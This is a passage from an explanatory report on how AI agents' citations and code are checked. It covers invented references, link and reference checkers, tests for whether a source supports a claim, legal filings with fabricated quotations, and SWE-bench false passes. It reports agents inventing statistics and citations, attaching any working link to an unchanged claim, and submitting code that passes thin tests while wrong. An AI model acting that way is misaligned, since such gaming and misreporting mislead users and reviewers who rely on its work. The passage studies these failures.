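Rao and colleagues also released their procedure as a small program, urlhealth, that an agent can call while it writes. It labels each link live, dead, likely invented or unknown, and the agent can then replace the bad ones. They report that, on 435 questions, the share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

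The full breakdown for GPT-5.1 is less favorable, with 0.6% of links dead and another 1.8% likely invented. For all three models, 10–20% of links remained "unknown". The tool also depends on the agent acting on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links did not open.

All of this repairs links without correcting the claims they are cited for. An agent that learns its link is dead can search for a page that supports the sentence, or it can attach any page that opens and leave the sentence alone. Both lower the link failure rate equally. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), agents answering biomedical questions gave 4,863 identifiers of papers and clinical trials, of which only about 35 (0.7%) were invented. The citations would have looked excellent in an audit that checked only whether sources exist, but some of the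 real identifiers belonged to papers that did not support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

A scholarly reference usually names a work without linking to it, though many include a DOI, a permanent identifier that redirects to the publisher's page. The best-documented cases of invented references come from AI conferences, whose papers anyone can download and check.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and invented details.

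The most awkward cases for an automated check are what Ansari calls "identifier hijacking", where a reference's identifier is valid but belongs to another paper. This was the main fault in four references and a secondary fault in 29. One reference named a paper on few-shot learning, but its identifier led to a real paper with a different title and authors. A link checker would accept this reference, and so might a reviewer who clicked the link and saw a paper. Ansari classified the faults alone, so the exact counts reflect one person's judgment.

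*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. A program extracted the references and searched several databases for each title. It scored the similarity of two titles as 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and *n* is the length of the longer title. The program flagged any reference with no match scoring at least 0.9, and people then searched for the work by hand.

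The program flagged 2,950 papers, and the audit confirmed invented references in about one in ten of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. A misread title can easily produce one flag, but such errors rarely recur within one reference list. The audit concentrated on references that appeared to cite ACL conferences or the preprint server arXiv, so it may have missed invented references to other sources.

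Conferences have since begun to screen papers themselves. In 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran a system that compared the references in submissions with several databases and a web search. The organisers admit to a "significant false positive rate". The system flagged references to foreign-language papers, for example, when authors had translated the titles into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore checked the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

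ACL ran its 2026 check later, on the final versions of accepted papers. Its chairs confirmed the flags by hand and rejected more than 100 papers. According to a later update, those papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

### When a database has no record

Human confirmation is necessary because reference checkers raise so many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five public checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. The checker that caught the most problems found 32 of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The five checkers each flagged between 20 and 53 good references.

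*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a larger test with 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. Each of the others contains one of 14 types of error, and the researchers planted most of these errors themselves. The types that are easier to detect include a DOI that leads nowhere. Harder ones include a real title with another paper's authors, and a title one word off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

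Thirteen independent checkers were tested on the 1,119 references in the main public set. One only looked up DOIs, and the other twelve were language models that judged each reference from memory. False-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%. The table lists five of the 13 checkers, followed by a version of GPT-5.1 that could search databases.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged |
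|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |

The ranking of the models is more stable than the exact figures. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10–37 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September. Most of the models also tended to flag papers too recent to be in their training data. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 75.9%.

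GPT-5.1 flagged even more correct references with database searches than without them, although a search can find papers that the model has never encountered. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing. But every database has gaps, such as the journal articles that nobody posted to arXiv.

To isolate the effect, they removed the model and applied three fixed rules to the same searches of Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open index of research) and arXiv.

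| Flag the reference if | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

A rough calculation shows why the rules differ so much. Suppose each of three databases holds 65% of real papers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lacks a given paper is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, while the chance that all three lack it is 0.35³, or about 4%. Real databases differ in size and overlap in content, but these figures are close to what Kim and colleagues measured.

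If a database of genuine records contains a work, the work exists. The first rule in the table relies on the converse, that if a work exists, the database contains it, which is false for every database. Even absence from several databases doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had a model with web search look for 75 references that had no adequate match in three databases, and eight turned out to be real.

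A checker will also flag real citations as fabricated if it treats a failed database request as "no record found". During the *HALLMARK* tests, a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, returned a 403 error for every request.

A database record is also becoming less reliable evidence that a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) warns that invented references are spreading from published papers into the databases people use to detect them. Ansari found a possible example of how this starts. One of the invented references at NeurIPS had already appeared, word for word, in an early version of someone else's preprint.

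### The two-stage remedy

Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack the work reduces false alarms, but it catches only a quarter of the faulty references. Many faulty references have a real title, so the search succeeds. A good checker therefore also has to compare the reference's details with the record it finds.

Kim and colleagues do both in a program called bibtex-updater. It flags a reference if the sources agree that no such work exists or if a record contradicts the reference's details, and it leaves doubtful cases undecided. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references. The other 237 went to a second stage, in which a language model could make up to five searches for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, and with any reference still unresolved counted as faulty, the two stages together flagged 99.0% of faulty references and 3.7% of correct ones. On a second set of references,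 they flagged 5.8% of correct ones.

The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, whose categories partly mirror the program's own steps, so they treat its scores as an upper bound and leave it out of the ranking. Some evidence suggests that the program does more than reproduce their labels, since it accepted 40 of the 52 real papers they had at first mislabelled as invented. It does less well outside machine learning. On biomedical references, the two stages wrongly flagged 18.9% of the correct ones.

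### How many flags are right

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on what share of the references are invented. Suppose a conference uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 10,000 references, of which 2% are invented.

- Of the 200 invented references, it flags 47.6%, or about 95.
- Of the 9,800 real ones, it flags 5%, or 490.
- Of the 585 flags, 95 are right, which is about 16%.

In general, if *p* is the share of invented references, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

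*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a given *p*, the share of flags that are correct depends only on the ratio of *d* to *f*. Claude Opus 4.7 detects almost twice as many faulty references as Gemini, but its false-alarm rate is three times as high, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct. The share for Gemini is 16%, and no other independent checker in *HALLMARK* does better.

The flags still save work, because someone can examine the 585 flagged references instead of all 10,000. They would be a poor basis for automatic rejection, because they include about five real references for every invented one. As with status codes, a pass is weak evidence that a reference exists, because about 1.1% of the references that pass are invented, compared with 2% of all references.

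The 2% is an assumption, and probably high for most published work. Badalova and Mayr summarise estimates of the share of references that were invented in 2025: 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site used heavily in the social sciences, and 0.2–0.4% in three other collections. Kim and colleagues measured the rate in real submissions and could not distinguish it from zero. If 0.3% of references are invented, fewer than 3% of Gemini's flags are correct.

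*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check 2.2 million references in papers on AI and computer security. The program searched one source after another and flagged a reference only if none of them produced a match. It flagged 2,530 references, of which 739 (29%) proved invalid. Because invalid references are so rare, the program had to raise false alarms on fewer than one reference in a thousand to reach even 29%. Reviewing the flags took 16 people about a month.

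A checker's flags are more likely to be right when references come straight from a language model, because more of those references are invented. Naser asked ten models without web search for references and estimated that 11–57% were invented. If 30% are invented and Gemini's error rates stay the same, about 80% of the references it flags would be invented. A checker may therefore be useful on an agent's first draft but nearly useless on a published bibliography.

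### Does a real work with wrong details count?

All of these rates depend on what counts as an invented reference, and the conferences disagree. Kim and colleagues report that under the 2026 instructions of ICML, a third machine-learning conference, a reference counts as invented only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. A swapped author list or the wrong venue isn't enough. ICLR's account groups documents that don't exist with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL made invented references grounds for rejection without defining them.

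In four of *HALLMARK*'s 14 types of error, the cited work exists and only its description is wrong. These four types make up about a quarter of the faulty references. The two-stage system ranks first when all 14 types count as errors. If flagging one of the four counts as a false accusation instead, 16 of 20 checkers change rank and bibtex-updater on its own ranks first, because it flags fewer real works.

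Rejecting a paper for naming the wrong conference in a citation seems harsh, because readers can still find the source and people made such mistakes long before language models existed. But an author left out of a citation loses credit for the work, and a garbled reference may be a sign that nobody opened the source.

A checker can report "no such work found" and "details differ" as separate verdicts and leave the response to the conference, which could reject papers for the first and ask for corrections for the second. A person needs to confirm even the second verdict. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing-education papers whose author lists seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a computing society. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the ACM's digital copy.

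## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

The refund agent's link opens a real page about refunds, but the time limit for a full refund on that page is 14 days, not the 30 the agent claimed. To catch the error, a person or a program has to read the page and compare it with the claim.

### Four relations between a source and a claim

A reader who relies on a citation usually assumes four things, each harder to check than the one before:

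1. The source exists.
2. It is on the topic of the claim.
3. It supports the claim, meaning that it says what the agent cited it for.
4. What it says is true.

The refund agent's citation meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

A cited source can also support a claim and still be wrong. Suppose a report states that a drug shortened hospital stays by two days, and it cites a paper that reports this result. The journal has since retracted the paper because the researchers made up their trial data.

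A citation check can show that a source supports a claim, but not that the claim is true, because the source may be wrong. A failed check doesn't show that the claim is false either, because an agent can attach the wrong source to a true claim.

### How a program tests for support

Agents often cite pages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim, and the way they search partly explains why. As Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe, retrieval systems convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then rank documents by how closely their embeddings match that of the claim. The usual measure for two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

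cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is close to 1 for texts about the same things. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore finds papers that mention X and Y, whether they found a benefit, found none or studied a different question. "Full refunds for 30 days" and "full refunds for 14 days" would probably also get a high score, although they contradict each other.

A test for support instead checks whether a passage in the source entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Such tests generally split the report into claims, usually one per sentence, and match each claim to its citation. They then find the relevant passage in the source and judge whether it entails the claim. The refund agent's claim that "the policy page promises full refunds for 30 days" fails this test because the sentence about 14 days does not entail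 it.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this test. A language model copies out every passage that supports a sentence, even partially. The program then confirms that these passages appear word for word in the material, so the model can't invent evidence. Finally, the model judges whether the passages together entail the sentence.

To test the program, the researchers had graduate students sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "no issues". Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The program's category matched the final label for 76% of the sentences. Some of the mismatches may be hard cases, since the students also sometimes disagreed with each other. On Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two students scored 0.71 with each other,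 and the program scored 0.62 against the final labels.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified*, a paper by researchers at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured the first three relations separately. The researchers gave 14 models 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then matched sentences to links, fetched the pages and ran three tests. The first checked whether the link returned any content. For the other two, a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows six of the 14 models.

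| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The pages GPT-5.4 cited were nearly always on topic, but fewer than half of its citations passed the support test. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this test, though almost a quarter of its citations still failed.

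The researchers also varied how much two of the models could search, by limiting the number of tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, both models' scores for working links and for relevance stayed above 92%. Anyone who monitored only those two scores would have seen no sign that the citations were getting worse.

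The paper's explanation is information overload. A model that has read dozens of pages may confuse them and credit one page with a fact from another. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The paper also doesn't report how many questions each score is based on, so the sudden fall from 37% to 17% at the end could be partly noise.

### How far the test itself lowers the scores

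The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's support score was 47.7%, but the other 52.3% of its claims were therefore not necessarily false. The refund agent's citation would fail if the page gave a 14-day limit or no time limit at all, though only the 14-day limit would show that the claim is wrong.

Some failures may come from how much of each page the program gave the judges. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. The paper does not specify whether the support judge received more. If it didn't, it would have missed a supporting sentence halfway down a long page.

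The program also had to infer which sentences each link covered. It applied a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without a link of its own. Writers often cite this way, but an agent may have cited the source only for the last sentence, and the others could then fail unfairly.

The judge is a language model that the paper doesn't name. People reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Without that figure, readers can't estimate how many of the failures are false alarms.

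*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, tested three of the same models and got very different results. It used 150 everyday questions based on trending topics. The study extracted factual claims and any references given for them, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Supported in *Cited but Not Verified* | Supported in *DailyReport* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 90.6% |
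| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest score of the three in one benchmark and the highest in the other. The benchmarks used different questions, judges and methods of matching claims to sources, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. But it does show that a support rate means little without a description of how it was measured. Rasheed and colleagues report that DeepTRACE, another audit of research agents, found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system.

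Even at 90.6%, the most favourable of these figures, a report with 100 cited claims would contain about nine that their sources don't support.

### Claims that no single passage settles

Entailment is easiest to judge when one sentence in the report corresponds to one sentence in the source. Many claims aren't like that.

The claim "The shop owed this customer $48" follows from the order record and the policy page together, but not from either alone. The order record gives the price and the date, and the policy page gives the rule. *Cited but Not Verified* judged each sentence-link pair separately, so a claim like this could fail twice even though the agent had cited everything it needed. This might also explain part of the decline with more searching, if agents that read more pages combine them more often.

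Hirsch and colleagues' method avoids this by pooling the passages before judging the sentence. But pooling can hide useless citations, because a sentence with one good source will pass no matter how many irrelevant ones the agent adds. Researchers therefore often report both citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, and citation precision, roughly the share of citations that contribute to that support.

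Missing hedges are harder to notice. Suppose the shop's page states that refunds "usually" arrive within five days, and the agent reports that they arrive within five days. The claim fails a strict entailment test because "usually" allows for exceptions, but a judge that focuses on names and figures could easily pass it, since the topic and the number both match. In medicine or economics, where sources often report that one thing "may" cause another, dropping the hedge can change the meaning of a whole report.

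A quoted number can also mislead when the quotation omits a condition. For example, a policy page might say "After day 14, the refund is 40% of the price", and an agent might quote only "the refund is 40% of the price". A search for the quoted words would find them without detecting the omission. Hirsch and colleagues test for this by asking whether the full document supports the extract. In two systems that copied extracts from web pages, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts failed this test.

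### Where the error enters

Many research agents are teams of models. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. A claim can go wrong at any of these stages.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems of this kind on 20 questions. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Sentences that needed a citation but had none counted as failures, so this measure is stricter than one that scores only cited sentences.

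The researchers traced each error back to its origin. They first tested whether the faulty sentence followed from the material the orchestrator had received, and whether the orchestrator had kept the right citations. If both were true, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the material.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support. In the rest, it used material without a source or left out some or all of the citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader. The errors in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, were mostly fabrications. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

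The orchestrator's share of the blame in AI-Q is surprisingly large, given that in a separate sample 70.8% of the researcher agent's sentences had an error, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the final report. The tracing method probably contributes too, because it works backward from the final report and stops at the first fault. If the orchestrator drops a citation, it gets the blame even if the note it used was also wrong.

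AI-Q's most reliable material was text the searcher had copied from a single page. When the researchers gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

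### Real cases that courts found misquoted

Court filings provide some of the best-documented failures, because opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to read the cited cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with fake citations or other AI-generated errors. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

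The total includes both invented cases and real cases that a filing misquoted or misdescribed, and many filings contain both. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem. It lists one false quotation and one misrepresentation, but no invented case, for *Donovan v. Thorson*, decided in New Mexico in 2025. An analysis on Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, though false quotations and misrepresented precedents were also frequent.

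Checking that a case exists does not reveal whether a brief misquotes or misstates it. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that it found she had drafted largely or entirely with AI. The opinion by Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements. For example, the brief claimed that the court in *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer. *Lewis* is a real case, but the court upheld the penalty. Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

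A program can catch a false quotation by searching the source for the quoted words. The Delaware Court of Chancery did the same in *An v. Archblock* (2025), where it looked for a quotation and could not find it in the cited case or any other.

But this check only works on text in quotation marks. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) describes a lawyer who learned that his brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries, people who must act on behalf of others. That decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the principle. The lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

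Human review did not prevent any of this. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a junior attorney and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, and that the lawyer himself chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

Charlotin's count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which may well be right for invented cases. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and a case that doesn't exist is much easier to notice than a real one described wrongly. The decline is therefore weaker evidence of fewer misdescriptions than of fewer invented cases.

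Connecting a model to a library of real cases doesn't solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%.

### When the source is wrong

A lawyer can describe a case accurately and still mislead the court if a higher court has since overturned it. Hicks gives a different remedy for each type of error. Looking up the citation exposes an invented case, and reading the case carefully exposes a misdescription. Careful reading won't show that a case is no longer good law, because the later ruling is in another document. Lawyers can find that ruling with a citator, an index of how later courts have treated a decision.

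The same applies to web pages. *DailyReport* scored the factual reliability of the cited sources separately from whether they supported the claims. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 85.8% for support but only 55.0% for reliability. GPT-5.4 had a smaller gap, with 90.6% for support and 81.4% for reliability. Checking only for support would have missed much of what was wrong with o3's citations.

In science, the clearest examples are retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no for 82%, 84% and 88% of the articles. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. A test on 34,070 other articles produced only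 28 false claims of retraction.

These results measure whether models recognise retracted papers, not how often agents rely on them. An agent with web access could look up a paper's status, but other evidence suggests that models don't raise the issue unprompted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

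Models and agents have many chances to encounter retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and estimated that it contained about a third of them. People also cite retracted papers. In a random sample of 400, 53% of those in the OpenAlex database had been cited a year or more after retraction.

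*Dead Science Walking* proposes that benchmarks for research agents should penalise such citations. Its score is

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support),

with the denominator set to 1 if there are no such citations. A paper cited as an example of a retraction doesn't count against the agent. Because retractions are rare, the paper estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 without any precautions. The score is therefore only informative for questions where retracted work is common, such as disputed medical treatments.

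Looking up whether a paper has been retracted is much more reliable than asking a model to remember. OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers it held from the sample as retracted. An agent could easily run this lookup on every paper it cites. However, the lookup will miss false results that no journal has acknowledged.

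## Passing tests as evidence that code is correct

Code is easier to check than a citation in one respect, because a program can run it and look at the result. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write a function that calculates refunds. The policy is still a full refund within 14 days and 40% after that. The agent writes four lines:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return price
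    return 0.4 * price
```

It also supplies two tests, each of which calls the function and asserts what the answer should be:

```python
assert refund(120, 10) == 120
assert refund(120, 45) == 48
```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the code, but a customer who returns a $120 order after 20 days would receive $120 instead of $48.

### A specification with gaps

A collection of tests, called a test suite, is a partial specification because it gives the right answer for only some inputs. It is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and a program *p* passes if *p*(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every *i*, whatever it does on other inputs. The refund function would pass its two tests with any whole-number limit from 10 to 44 days, so 35 versions of it pass, but only the one with a limit of 14 is right.

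Two more tests, at 14 and 15 days, would reject the other 34. But if those tests also used a price of $120, a function that paid $48 for every late return, whatever the price, would still pass. If the expected answers are right, passing the suite shows that the program handles the tested inputs correctly, but not that it follows the policy.

### Running a line without checking it

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or decision outcomes that the tests run. DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical airborne programs. The refund suite has full coverage, and would still have it if the tests called the function without checking the amount it returned. The tests would then pass for any amount.

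*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) measured the gap between running code and checking its behavior in 11 Java projects. For each outcome of a yes-or-no decision that the tests covered, the researchers forced the program to take the other outcome and reran the tests. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test failed. In a sample of 22 of these cases, about a third were harmless because the forced change made no difference to the program's results. In half of the sample, detecting the change required a new input rather than a stricter assertion.

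One example is a function that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tries one pair that touches and one that overlaps. If a fault makes the function treat every pair as touching, the test still passes because a separate condition rejects the overlapping pair. Adding a pair separated by a gap exposes the fault without changing coverage.

In more extreme cases, every test still passes after someone deletes the entire body of a function that the tests run. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) reports that such "pseudo-tested" functions made up 6–53% of the functions run by tests in most of the projects studied. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found them in all 21 projects they examined. In their example, a list updates a version number whenever someone adds an item, but the test checks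 only the list's length. Developers reviewed 101 pseudo-tested functions and thought only 30 were worth testing better, so unchecked code isn't always a serious gap.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

Most of the evidence about agents' code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a written report of a fault or request for a feature, that a developer had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent doesn't see the tests, which come in two sets. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others pass both before and after the developer's fix, and check that other features still work.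 The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 candidates. Three experts reviewed each candidate to remove tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

The original developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one. As a result, some incorrect solutions pass and some correct ones fail.

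### Wrong changes that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer edited as part of the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on the passing changes from three agents. On average, 7.8% of those changes failed.

The researchers then had a model write tests that would show a difference in behaviour between the agent's change and the developer's. The model produced such a test for 29.6% of the passing changes. A change that behaves differently can still be correct, because an issue can leave details open. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing changes and judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing changes were wrong, and that counting these as correct had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

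In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote extra tests for two versions of SWE-bench and regraded code changes that had passed. They found 345 wrong changes, some of which had passed because the tests were too thin and others because the grader had parsed the test logs incorrectly. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in two inputs. The original test covered only the case in which both inputs had gaps, so it missed that an agent's change crashed when only one did.

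*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, re-graded 11,041 passing changes from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The *UTBoost* tests had rejected only 105 of the same changes, so the measured rate of false passes depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

When the researchers examined 100 of the rejected changes by hand, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Some verdicts are debatable. One task involved giving a database password to another program as text. The original test used a text password, and 25 changes passed it but would fail if the password were stored as a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, but the new test requires support for them because the developer's fix included it.

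These figures suggest that passing the original tests roughly halves the chance that a change is wrong. Thirty agents tried 500 tasks each, for a total of 15,000 attempts. If the stronger tests are right, 8,857 of the 11,041 passing changes were correct and 20% were wrong. If every failed attempt was also wrong, then 41% of all attempts were wrong. Under the same assumptions, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong changes, or 36%.

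In *SWE-ABS*, testing more lines of code exposed false passes in only a few more tasks. The first batch of new tests exposed at least one false pass in 190 of the 500 tasks, and adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised this to 198. The number rose to 251 only when the researchers created plausible wrong changes and wrote tests to reject them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used a similar method to look for gaps in the tests. They altered the developer's fix so that it behaved differently, then ran the original tests. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version passed, which means the test suite could accept a wrong change. This figure doesn't measure how often agents submit wrong changes. When the researchers added their own tests, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2–9.0%.

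In a sample of these tasks, the most common weakness (55.8%) was that the tests covered too few inputs. Other tests missed part of what the fix had changed. In one task, a developer changed how the web framework Django encodes special characters and updated a second function that decodes them to build links. An agent changed only the encoding, but its code passed because the tests never checked a link.

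Li and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues for the claim that 29.6% of passing changes are incorrect. The source doesn't support that claim, because 29.6% is the share of passing changes that behaved differently from the developer's fix.

### What maintainers would merge

Extra tests find only the faults they check for, whether a person or a model wrote the tests. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

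Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with past decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, merge rates were 35 percentage points below the automated scores before this correction and about 24 points below after it.

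The 24-point gap overstates how often the tests pass changes that break other code or don't fix the issue. Maintainers could also reject a change because it was badly written, for example too long or at odds with the project's conventions, and the tests don't check for that. The full gap is the relevant figure for whether the project could merge a change as it stands.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many more of the unsuccessful changes failed only on quality. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. METR suggests that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints.

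The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests later models and grades their code changes against criteria that maintainers wrote for deciding whether to merge. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This score isn't directly comparable with METR's result, because the tasks are larger and the scoring gives partial credit. Cognition also sells its own coding agent.

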